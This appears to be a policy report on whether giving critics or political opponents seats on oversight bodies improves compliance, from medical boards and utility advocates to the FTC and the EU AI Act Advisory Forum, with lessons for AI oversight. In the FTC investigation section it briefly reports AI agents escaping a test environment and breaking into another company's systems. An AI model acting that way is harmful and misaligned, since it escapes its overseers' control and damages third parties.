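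Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested whether the share of outsiders on 65 boards affected how often they disciplined doctors, using membership data from four years between 1993 and 2003. They compared each board with itself as its make-up changed, so permanent differences between states could not distort the result. The share of outsiders had no statistically significant effect on how often boards took away licences, restricted them or issued reprimands. Resources did have an effect: boards took about seven disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors on average, and one more board member per 1,000 doctors added 1.14 actions, while one more full-time employee added 0.28.

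The study could only detect the effect of small changes. In 2003, outsiders held between 10 and 30 per cent of the seats on 42 of the 65 boards, and they never held a majority on any board. On a ten-member board, a typical change might have been replacing one doctor with one patient. Law and Hansen also understood that boards usually needed near unanimity to make a decision, and took this as a sign that even a few outsiders could have real influence. But if a board needs near unanimity to punish a doctor, the members who gain influence are mostly those who want to be lenient.

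An earlier study by Andrew Dolan and Nicole Urban, covering 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more outsiders disciplined doctors more often. Dolan and Urban did not adjust for permanent differences between boards, which may have skewed their result. When Law and Hansen left out that adjustment, they too found that outsiders increased discipline in the category that includes reprimands. The role of outsiders may also have changed. In the 1960s and 1970s, medical boards received little attention and disciplined almost nobody. By the 1990s, malpractice suits, consumer groups and health insurers were all pressing doctors, who had their own reasons to protect the profession's reputation. An outsider could add less to a board already trying to look strict.

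Rates of discipline rose eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, while boards were gaining public members. The boards were also getting more money, more independence and better staff, so the new members may not have caused the increase.

Discipline measures enforcement, and neither study shows whether doctors behaved better or patients became safer. Later research has not answered these questions. Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, reused Law and Hansen's data to study how boards respond to state legislatures. Allensworth and Gallagher write that no legal article on disciplining doctors has directly addressed how to design the regulator.

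### Consumer advocates in electricity cases

An American electricity company usually needs a state commission's permission to raise its prices. In a rate review, the commission decides what return on equity the company may earn, meaning its profit as a percentage of what shareholders have invested. Households pay the resulting prices. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, they could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings, so legislatures created independent offices to represent them.

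A consumer advocate takes part in a case as a party and has no seat or vote on the commission. It has the right to see whatever the company files, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission cannot simply ignore its arguments, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, describe a 2006 case in which the Illinois company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 per cent. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent, less than its own staff had recommended.

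Fremeth and colleagues analysed all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electricity companies between 1980 and 2007. The average return on equity that commissions allowed was 13.5 per cent, and it was about 0.45 percentage points lower in states with a consumer advocate. For a typical company with $1.75 billion of equity, that difference is $7.9 million a year, which is several times the cost of running a typical advocate's office but only about $6 for the average household. Advocates seem to have saved households more, about $42 a year, by shifting costs on to businesses, but this estimate relies on only three states that created an advocate after 1990.

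These results show that the commission was less generous to the company, which is a measure of stringency, not compliance. There is some evidence that companies also behaved differently, since in any given year a company was 14 percentage points less likely to go through a rate review if its state had an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues think companies controlled their costs more tightly or put off asking for increases because they expected a fight. An AI developer that expected a well-prepared critic at every approval hearing might similarly test more beforehand, or it might look for ways to avoid needing approval.

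The comparison over time has limited data from before the advocates existed. Only 16 of the 33 states with advocates created them after the data begin in 1980, and 12 of those did so by 1984, so those 12 have at most a few years of earlier decisions to compare with. From the mid-1980s, commissions across the country were also allowing lower returns as interest rates fell. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for interest rates, but anything else pushing returns down at the time could make the advocates look more effective than they were.

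### Fisheries run by fishers

Eight regional councils write the plans for fishing in American federal waters, including annual catch limits. Their voting members are state and federal officials and appointees of the Secretary of Commerce. Many of the appointees fish for a living, so these councils are mainly comparable to an AI oversight body that gives seats to developers. *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* (Okey, 2003) found that commercial fishing interests held 49 per cent of the appointed seats between 1990 and 2001, recreational fishing interests held 33 per cent, and everyone else held 17 per cent.

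The law does little to change this balance. It tells the Secretary to appoint a fair mix of commercial and recreational fishers, but NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024) explains that this duty does not extend to environmental groups. Some still get seats, and NOAA Fisheries' *Department of Commerce Announces 2025 Appointments to the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2025) lists environmental organisations among the groups that council members represent. Members may not vote on a decision that would particularly benefit them, but one test for this is whether a member has more than 10 per cent of the catch. Under that test, members with smaller shares could together take nearly all the fish and still vote on how many to catch. In 2023, the eight councils recorded one recusal.

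Okey thinks the dominance of fishing interests may be the most fundamental reason for the failures of fisheries management. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2003) also blames conflicts of interest and a lack of diverse views. Neither source could compare the councils with similar ones that had more critics. Okey proposed a test in which the law would fix the public's share of seats.

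Holahan (2012), in *Investigating interest group representation on the Pacific Fisheries Management Council*, disputes the idea that industry members act together to permit overfishing. He argues that if they did, they should vote as a bloc, but where members came from explained their votes between 2006 and 2009 better than their interest group did. This is evidence against a simple account of industry capture. But fishers from Oregon and California could disagree about how to divide the catch while all preferring a high total, and a record of contested votes would mostly show the disagreement.

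A fishery council also may not set an annual catch above the level that its scientific committee or a peer review recommends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026). Fishers can therefore argue for a lower limit or a different division of the catch, but they cannot outvote the scientists to get a higher total. An AI oversight body with developer seats could work similarly, with independent experts setting the minimum amount of testing and the full body deciding the rest. The experts would need protection, though, since each fishery council appoints its own scientific committee.

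The results are mixed. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, counts 52 fish stocks that have recovered under American rebuilding plans and 42 that remained overfished as of 2025. Excessive fishing continued on many of the 42, even though the law requires managers to end it immediately. These figures do not show whether the board seats slowed recovery, because warming seas or bad estimates of fish numbers could also have that effect.

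Other countries have tried co-management, in which local fishers share responsibility with the government. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes, from community empowerment to the number of fish. Forty per cent did well on at least six outcomes, and 17 per cent did well on one or none. Co-management typically failed without strong local leaders, social cohesion and incentives such as a secure share of the catch, according to the University of Washington. The scores are a poor measure of compliance because they cover so many different outcomes. All 130 fisheries were co-managed, so the study does not show how they would have done under government control alone.

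In *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems*, Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues (2012) studied 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. They interviewed 960 people who used the fisheries, and 88 per cent said that people mostly or fully followed the rules. The figure reflects what fishers said about their own communities, and there is no equivalent figure for places where the government made the rules alone.

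Reported compliance was higher where penalties increased with the seriousness and frequency of the offence. It was lowest where a community had exclusive rights to its fishing grounds, partly because villagers in canoes could not catch intruders in motorboats. The design of the arrangements had little effect on how many fish were left, which depended more on how close the markets were and how heavily people relied on fishing. Fishers could therefore follow their rules and still overfish. Still, co-managed reefs had 350 kilograms of fish per hectare, about twice the 177 on reefs without local management. Reefs closed to fishing had 619.

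These fishers could often see each other's boats, and a neighbour who took too much left less for everyone else. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. But they usually cannot watch each other's tests, so a rule they wrote together would probably need outside inspectors to work as well as the fishers' rules did.

### Negotiated rules and lawsuits

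American agencies normally draft a rule themselves, publish the draft and invite comments. Under negotiated rulemaking, an agency first forms a committee representing the interests the rule would affect, such as manufacturers, environmental groups and state officials, and joins it as a member. The committee tries to agree on a draft, usually by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The agency can then write the rule itself, so this veto is much weaker than the power to keep an old rule in place.

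Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected that people who had helped to write a rule would be less likely to challenge it in court. The political scientist Cary Coglianese tested this in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He found that opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency had completed, compared with about a quarter of all the agency's rules and about a third of its significant ones. He also found that negotiation saved little time.

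Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged in court whatever the procedure, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. The result is much stronger evidence against the supporters' hopes, because if negotiation had reduced the risk to 10 per cent, the chance of six or more challenges would have been about one in 2,000.

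Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to devise the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that simply counting lawsuits gives a narrow complaint as much weight as an attack on the whole rule. He also thought Coglianese had underestimated how much time negotiation saved. His point about lawsuits is reasonable, since an agency would much rather settle a dispute over one clause than lose the entire rule. But lawsuits against ordinary rules can also be narrow or end in a settlement, so his objection would support negotiation only if lawsuits against negotiated rules were less serious than those against ordinary ones.

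Coglianese suggests that negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who should have been included or whether the agency kept to the agreement. People may still prefer it. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who took part in making eight negotiated and six ordinary rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, and found the negotiators more satisfied. Satisfaction and lawsuits measure acceptance rather than compliance, since a company can sue over a rule while following it. An AI developer that helps negotiate a code might therefore still sue over how a regulator interprets it, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it tested its models any less.

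### Advisory groups at EU agencies

Several EU agencies must consult a permanent group of stakeholders, much as the European Commission consults the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Of the 30 members of the European Banking Authority's group, 13 represent financial institutions, 13 represent employees, consumers, other users and small businesses, and four are independent academics. If the group cannot agree, a third of its members, or those who represent one category of stakeholder, may issue separate advice, but they cannot stop the Authority from acting. The Authority's board, made up mainly of national regulators, chooses the members from the names that stakeholders propose, so a consumer group's most combative candidate may not get a place.

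*EU agencies' stakeholder bodies*, by Madalina Busuioc and Torbjørg Jevnaker, examines whether stakeholder groups give politicians more control over an agency, make it more legitimate, or bias it towards certain interests. Those questions are about how agencies set up and use the groups. To find an effect on compliance, researchers would have to compare how closely banks or other firms followed rules that had gone through different kinds of consultation.

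### A citizens' council with its own budget

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress blamed the disaster partly on complacency among the companies and officials who were supposed to monitor the tankers and the terminal, and thought that involving local people would help prevent more complacency. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, it provided for citizens' councils to monitor oil shipping in Alaska.

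The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has a contract with Alyeska, the company that oil firms set up to run the Trans-Alaska pipeline and its terminal. Under the contract, Alyeska must fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline, give it access to the terminal and leave it independent. The funding began at about $2 million a year. Towns, Alaska Native groups, commercial fishers, environmentalists and tourism businesses each choose their own delegates, so neither Alyeska nor the government can fill the seats with allies. The US Coast Guard checks each year that the council still serves the purposes of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

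The council cannot fine Alyeska or order it to do anything. Its power comes from its staff and its ability to pay for research that the company might not want to see. In 2023, after terminal workers had raised concerns, it published an outside assessment that was highly critical of the terminal's safety culture. An AI equivalent could hire people to repeat a developer's safety tests, or take complaints from the developer's engineers.

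The Sound has not had a spill on the same scale since 1989. This is weak evidence that the council works, because Congress also required tankers to have double hulls, tugs now escort them more closely, and much less oil flows through the pipeline. Major spills were also rare before the council existed. An AI oversight body meant to prevent catastrophes would be similarly hard to judge, since years without a catastrophe might reflect good oversight or luck. A more informative test would compare smaller failures, such as late repairs or skipped inspections, before and after the council could examine them.

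### Where critics get a role

Places that create a role for critics may already differ from those that don't. Suppose that, with or without an advocate, ten states that favour consumers would allow utilities a 13 per cent return and ten others would allow 13.5 per cent. If only the first ten appoint advocates, a simple comparison will show returns half a percentage point lower in states with advocates, even though the advocates had no effect on them.

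*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions were better than economic ones at predicting which states created consumer advocates. Democratic governments that were unsure of re-election were especially likely to create them, apparently to protect their policies from their successors. Such governments might also have appointed commissioners who were tough on utilities.

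Fremeth and colleagues tried to address this problem by using state ombudsman offices, which investigate complaints against the government. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have a consumer advocate, and ombudsmen take no part in rate reviews. Using this link raised the estimate of the advocates' effect from 0.45 to 0.83 percentage points. The method works only if states with ombudsmen do not differ in any other way that affects utilities. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that these states may be more sympathetic to consumers, which could also influence the commissioners directly, so the larger estimate is not obviously better than the smaller one.

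Selection is probably less of a problem for the medical boards, because Law and Hansen found that past rates of discipline did not predict changes in a board's membership. For negotiated rules, selection could distort the results in either direction. By law, agencies are supposed to use the procedure where agreement seems likely, which should mean fewer lawsuits, but they may be most tempted to use it for rules that people are already fighting over.

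The distortion most likely to affect evidence on AI oversight is the one seen in Alaska, where a disaster led to the council and to many other reforms at once. A government that gives critics a seat on an oversight body after an AI accident will probably also hire more inspectors and raise fines. Developers would then have good reasons to comply better even if the critics had no influence.

### Money, information and votes

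Commissions seem to decide differently when consumer advocates take part, even though the advocates have no vote. In 2009, the average advocate had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. Adding more public members, who can vote, to medical boards had no detectable effect. The two studies measured different things, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that critics may gain more from money, documents and a right to a reasoned answer than from a seat on the board. On an AI oversight body, a consumer group with one vote and no staff would probably be in a weaker position than a group with no vote that could see the test results and hire its own experts.

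Funding for critics also has to be hard to take away. Advocates variously receive money from the state budget, a charge on utilities, membership fees or donations, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy (2022). A charge on AI developers could also fund critics, provided that a law or long contract fixed the amount. If a developer could review the payment every year, critics would have to consider their budgets before publishing anything that embarrassed it.

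A right to take part does little for people who cannot afford to use it. Before Ontario had a public advocate, its energy regulator let consumers take part in hearings, but large industrial and commercial users dominated, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). On an AI oversight body, a seat open to "users" might similarly go to a bank that buys a chatbot rather than to the customers who have to use it to dispute a loan.

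Even funded critics have to choose which issues to pursue. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that American consumer advocates now have to cover working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as rate reviews. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates had the most effect on companies with a large share of their state's market, probably because they spent more time on those companies. Critics on an AI body would probably concentrate on the few biggest developers. That is sensible if they pose the biggest risks, but a smaller company with a dangerous model could escape attention.

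None of this research shows what would happen if critics held most of the seats. They never had a majority on the medical boards or, as a group, in the EU's banking body, and their opponents held the majority on the fishery councils.

One result from the medical boards also goes against the case for more outside involvement. When a board became fully independent of the state government, it took 1.66 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, an increase of nearly a quarter. Only a few boards changed status, and the doctors who ran them were under public pressure to look strict. Still, boards dominated by doctors became tougher when politicians had less control over them, while giving the public more seats made no measurable difference. Someone designing an AI oversight body who can't win every concession might reasonably seek protection from interference and enough staff before another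 seat for critics.

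## What happened when political opponents were guaranteed seats?

Governments usually prefer to choose who oversees them, but some political systems give the government's opponents a role in oversight. An opposition politician chairs the committee that examines the British government's spending, parties nominate the members of many electoral commissions, and American law limits how many members of one party can sit on certain regulatory commissions. Political opponents resemble an AI developer's critics more closely than the public members of a medical board do, because they have a strong motive to find fault.

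### Opposition chairs of public accounts committees

The House of Commons set up its Committee of Public Accounts in 1861 to check how the government spends public money. A member of the opposition chairs it, but the governing party normally has most of the seats, so the chair would lose any vote on party lines. The chair's influence depends largely on the National Audit Office, which is independent of ministers and reports on whether departments spent their money well. The committee questions senior civil servants in public about these reports and makes recommendations. The government replies to each recommendation in writing.

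Since 2010, MPs of all parties have elected the chair from among the opposition candidates. The first chair they elected, Labour's Margaret Hodge, was not mild, although this system would let the governing side pick the mildest opponent. In 2012 her committee questioned executives from Google, Amazon and Starbucks about how little tax they paid in Britain, and Starbucks soon promised to pay about £20 million over two years. This suggests that a critic in the chair may change what a company does, but campaigners were also urging a boycott of Starbucks cafés, which may have contributed to the promise. The payment was also not compliance, because nobody had shown that Starbucks broke the law.

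David McGee's *The Overseers* (2002) found that opposition members chaired about two-thirds of public accounts committees in the Commonwealth. Rick Stapenhurst, Riccardo Pelizzo and colleagues later analysed a World Bank Institute survey in which committee chairs rated their own results. Most chairs said governments often accepted their recommendations, and somewhat fewer said governments often carried them out. Chairs reported disciplinary action and changes in the law much less often.

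It is hard to tell from the survey how much an opposition chair adds. The chairs had reason to think well of their own work, and a committee seeking cross-party agreement may recommend only what the government can easily accept. In Australia's federal parliament, a member of the governing party usually chairs the equivalent committee, and defenders of the practice argue that an ally is better able to persuade ministers to act. An AI developer might likewise listen more to a friendly chair, who might also ask for less.

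### Party nominees on electoral commissions

An electoral commission needs the losing parties to accept its decisions, so it offers a more direct test of whether giving opponents a seat makes them comply. Federico Estévez, Eric Magar and Guillermo Rosas studied Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute in *Partisanship in Non-Partisan Electoral Agencies and Democratic Compliance* (2008). Officially, independent experts ran the institute, but appointing them took a two-thirds vote in the lower house of Congress, so the large parties bargained over the names and each sponsored some of the members.

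Estévez, Magar and Rosas found that the members' votes tended to reflect which party had sponsored them. They argue that this partisanship helped the institute because a party with its own people inside could watch for cheating and bargain over disputed rules, so it had more reason to follow the rules and accept the results.

Mexico's next two presidential elections fit their argument. All three large parties helped choose the council appointed in 1996, and in 2000 the Institutional Revolutionary Party accepted defeat after 71 years in power. In 2003 Congress chose a new council without the agreement of the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution. That party's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, officially lost the 2006 election by just over half a percentage point, rejected the result and led mass protests.

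Two elections are too few to support a firm conclusion, though, and any party might dispute such a close defeat. López Obrador also challenged his much clearer loss in 2012, after his party had regained a say in appointments.

*Electoral Governance Matters* (2008), by Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo, is more favourable to independence. It compared presidential elections across Latin America and found that they tended to be better where a professional, independent commission ran them, even after allowing for other political and economic differences. The two findings are compatible, because this one is about how well a country runs its elections and the other is about why parties accept them. It is also hard to say which finding Mexico supports, since its institute was formally independent but partisan in practice.

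Political parties have to obey the electoral rules, so the Mexican evidence applies mainly to seats for developers rather than to seats for critics. A developer might accept a failed safety test more readily if its own delegate had seen its rivals take the same test. The Latin American comparison also suggests that professional staff should do the testing, whoever sits on the board.

### Party limits on American commissions

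The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five seats. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) reports that more than half of the federal government's multimember agencies have a similar limit.

A president could comply by choosing people from the other party who agree with him. A 1976 report for a Senate committee claimed that presidents of both parties had done this. Feinstein and Hemel tested the claim with data on 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each person's political views from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative.

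| President | Average score of appointees from his own party | Average score of appointees from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Carter (Democrat) | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Reagan (Republican) | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| Clinton (Democrat) | −0.88 | 0.75 |
| George W. Bush (Republican) | 0.87 | −0.83 |
| Obama (Democrat) | −1.02 | 0.90 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were close to the centre on average, but those George W. Bush appointed were nearly as liberal as Clinton's. The Republicans Obama appointed were slightly more conservative than Bush's. By the 1990s, then, party limits were putting real opponents on these commissions.

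Feinstein and Hemel think the main reason is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became scarce, so presidents could no longer find many allies in the other party. Pressure from the Senate seems to explain less, because the gap was not noticeably larger when the president's opponents controlled part of Congress. Party membership now reveals a lot about what an American politician wants. Belonging to "civil society" reveals less, because the term covers both groups that want to halt AI development and groups that AI companies fund, so a developer that had to fill a critic seat from civil society could probably still find an ally.

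Feinstein and Hemel found donation records for only 80 per cent of the appointees, and people may donate for reasons other than their beliefs. They also measured appointees' views, not what the agencies did. They cite an unpublished 2007 paper by Daniel Ho, who found that party strongly predicted how members of the Federal Communications Commission voted, even after allowing for which party's president had appointed them. So appointees from the opposing party probably vote differently, but neither study shows whether companies followed the rules better as a result.

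### The removal of the Democratic commissioners

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do. On 18 March, according to Ballotpedia, Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and told the two Democrats their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

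Slaughter sued and won in a federal district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. The majority overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent.

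The justices left some room for independent bodies. They noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and they did not decide whether the president can dismiss members of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, at will. In a separate case, they upheld an order that keeps one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in her post while she challenges her removal. But a federal AI commission that wrote binding rules, investigated developers and sued them would closely resemble the FTC. Congress could probably reserve a seat on it for a critic, but the president could then dismiss her for her criticism.

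The law still limits each party to three members, but it does not require anyone to appoint members of the minority party, so it never fully guaranteed them seats. At the start of December 2026, the FTC had two members, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. In November, Trump had nominated a third Republican, Christopher Mufarrige, to Bedoya's old seat, and his confirmation would leave two seats empty, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that the administration was hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats took control of Congress in January.

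Presidents used to fill minority seats mostly out of custom, by pairing a nominee from each party. Trump did so in his first term, when he nominated Richard Glick, a registered Democrat who had long donated to the party's candidates, to the federal energy commission alongside a Republican. Feinstein and Hemel used Glick as an example of a real opponent in *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*.

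In 2026 Trump nominated a Republican to the Federal Communications Commission without also nominating a Democrat, although two of the five seats were vacant. Every Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee asked its chairman to delay the nomination, but he refused, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz not Swayed by Calls to Drop Thumann Nomination from Wednesday Markup* (2026). Democratic senators had been asking for paired nominations since April 2025, according to the committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026). An AI oversight body's charter could prevent a critic's seat from staying empty by letting an outside organisation fill it directly if the appointing authority misses a deadline.

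### A one-party commission investigates AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026, the smaller FTC confirmed that it was investigating the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ferguson had begun the investigation before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

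In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

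Evidently a regulator does not need members from the opposing party to start a serious investigation. Such members may matter more later, when the FTC decides what to do with the evidence. Ferguson has said that reviews of the logs showed the AI systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. A Democratic commissioner could have read the companies' replies, questioned that interpretation, alerted the new Democratic majority in Congress, and published a dissent if the FTC settled on lenient terms. Koenig (2026) notes in *A Single-Party FTC May Make Complaint OKs Easier, At A Cost* that Ferguson may face fewer dissents but loses the moderating influence of needing support from both parties.

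Members of the same party can also deadlock. In July 2026 Ferguson wanted to impose conditions on a $1.8 billion merger between the quantum computing company IonQ and the chipmaker SkyWater, but Meador saw too little evidence that it would harm competition. The vote tied, so the deal closed without conditions, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy*. While the FTC has only two members, either could block a complaint against an AI developer in the same way. Adding political opponents does not necessarily prevent ties. The FTC once split 2–2 over whether to bring a case against Microsoft, and the Department of Justice brought one instead.

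One-party control may also make enforcement less predictable. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect greater presidential control to make the FTC's enforcement vary more between administrations. Steadier enforcement raises compliance only if it is also strict enough. Suppose a developer complies only if its chance of being penalised is above one in six, and that chance is 30 per cent under one party and 5 per cent under the other. The developer will comply only while the stricter party governs. If a balanced commission kept the chance at the average of 17.5 per cent, the developer would always comply. But if the stricter party's figure were 25 per cent, the average would be 15 per cent and the developer would never comply.

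### Why parties accept restraint

Parties have a reason to protect their opponents' seats that AI developers lack, because parties expect to be in opposition themselves. Suppose a party gains 4 points from each term in which it governs without opposition oversight and loses 6 from each term in which its rival does. If both keep the oversight, neither gains or loses points. The table shows what happens over ten terms if both abandon it.

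| | Terms in control | Terms under the other side | Result of abandoning oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched party | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Dominant party | 8 | 2 | +20 |
| AI developer | 10 | 0 | +40 |

A party that expects to govern for fewer than six of the ten terms does better by keeping the oversight. An AI developer stays in charge of its own company regardless, because no voters can replace it with its critics.

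American party limits offer presidents a similar bargain. Without a limit, a new president might inherit a commission of five opponents and have to wait for three to leave before his side had a majority. With the limit, he inherits at most three opponents and may need only one vacancy. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that an effective limit is less threatening to a sitting president than it first appears.

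But the dismissals at the FTC show that the prospect of losing power does not always restrain the party in office. Trump dismissed the Democratic commissioners even though the next Democratic president will be able to dismiss Republican ones. He may have valued control now more than his party's influence later, or expected the Democrats to do the same eventually anyway.

A developer could still face something like alternation in power if it expected a government that agreed with its critics to take office soon. It might then voluntarily give those critics a seat, hoping for milder laws. Rival developers on an industry body have a more lasting reason for restraint, because a company that helps weaken inspection of its own models also weakens inspection of its competitors'. But they might all prefer weak inspections, and unlike political parties, they would not need to win over voters who disagreed.

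## What role do public AI oversight bodies give to critics?

American limits on how many commissioners can belong to one party are easy to check, because party membership is clear-cut. The EU's AI Act sets a vaguer test for its Advisory Forum. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small firms and larger ones. It does not require any member to disagree with AI developers, so a non-commercial member could agree with them on every issue.

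Even so, the Forum gives critics a larger role than most public AI bodies do. ECNL, a non-profit with a staff member on the Forum, calls it the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how officials apply the Act. Governments elsewhere have mostly relied on their own officials or on auditors.

### Who sits on the Advisory Forum

Five organisations have permanent places. Two are the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the other three, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write European technical standards. Only the Fundamental Rights Agency has a role similar to a critic's. According to the agency itself (FRA, 2026), the 174 members whom the Commission chose from more than 700 applicants are in addition to these five, making 179 in all.

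Developers are well represented. Besides OpenAI and other leading developers, Lupa.cz lists Cohere and Hugging Face, along with the industry associations DigitalEurope, BDI and ACEA. One commercial representative can also act for many firms. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association represents more than 650 member companies, according to Noxtua's *Dr. Robert Kilian appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum*.

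ECNL counts 36 members from registered non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest. A fifth is probably the most these groups have, because trade associations are often non-profits too and may be among the 36. European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) names four AI industry associations with seats: the European AI Forum itself and its German, Lithuanian and Czech members. Lupa.cz lists three more. If all seven were among the 36, the remaining 29 members would hold one in six of the 174 seats, and some of those 29 could be research institutes.

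The label "civil society" doesn't reliably identify critics either. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 150*, counts the social partners as part of civil society, which in EU usage means trade unions and employers' organisations. A civil society seat could therefore go to a union that wants tougher testing or to an employers' federation that wants less. Academics presumably count as non-commercial too, whatever they think of AI companies.

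If all 36 non-profits were critics and all 179 members could vote, the non-profits could block an opinion on their own only under a four-fifths majority rule. Blocking one would take 90 votes under a simple majority rule and 60 under a two-thirds rule. Their right to speak, and to record a dissent if the Forum's rules allow it, is probably worth more to them than their votes.

Critics did better in the Forum's leadership, where the balance rule gave non-commercial members half of the positions, far more than the non-profits' share of the seats. Members adopted rules of procedure on 16 November 2026 and, at the same meeting, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who works on fundamental rights, as the non-commercial co-chair. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Santos Nunes, comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company, so neither co-chair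 represents a developer of the most advanced models. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera presented the Forum to the AI Board, the committee of member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

### What happened while the Forum did not exist

ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025) set a deadline of 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. In April, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The signatories of Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, a public service union and Lázaro Cabrera's organisation. They wrote that many discussions were mainly between the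 AI Office and the AI Board, so outsiders needed contacts in Brussels to have any influence.

During those months, officials worked on guidelines on prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, and the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), discussion of the amendments was limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. Companies that weren't ready for the original deadline no longer risked breaking the rules, but only because the rules did not apply yet.

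An earlier Forum probably would not have stopped this, because it gives opinions only on request and the European Parliament and the member states had the final say on the amendments. The critics also had some access to officials through ad hoc meetings, which they welcomed in their letter. But they reasonably argued there that a shared forum, unlike separate meetings, lets each side see what the other is asking for.

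The Forum then went another five months without co-chairs or rules of procedure. The AI Office had begun enforcing the Act in August. The Act requires the Forum to meet only twice a year. Members are unpaid, which is a bigger problem for a small charity than for Google. American consumer advocates, by contrast, have staff and budgets for this kind of work.

### How the Forum's advice could reach a developer

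The Forum cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to do anything. Its advice has the clearest path to a developer's duties through technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into things an engineer can test:

1. The Commission drafts a request for the European standards organisations to write a standard. It must consult the Forum and other stakeholders at this point, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains.
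2. A committee of the standards organisations writes the standard.
3. The Commission decides whether to accept it and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal.
4. The law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

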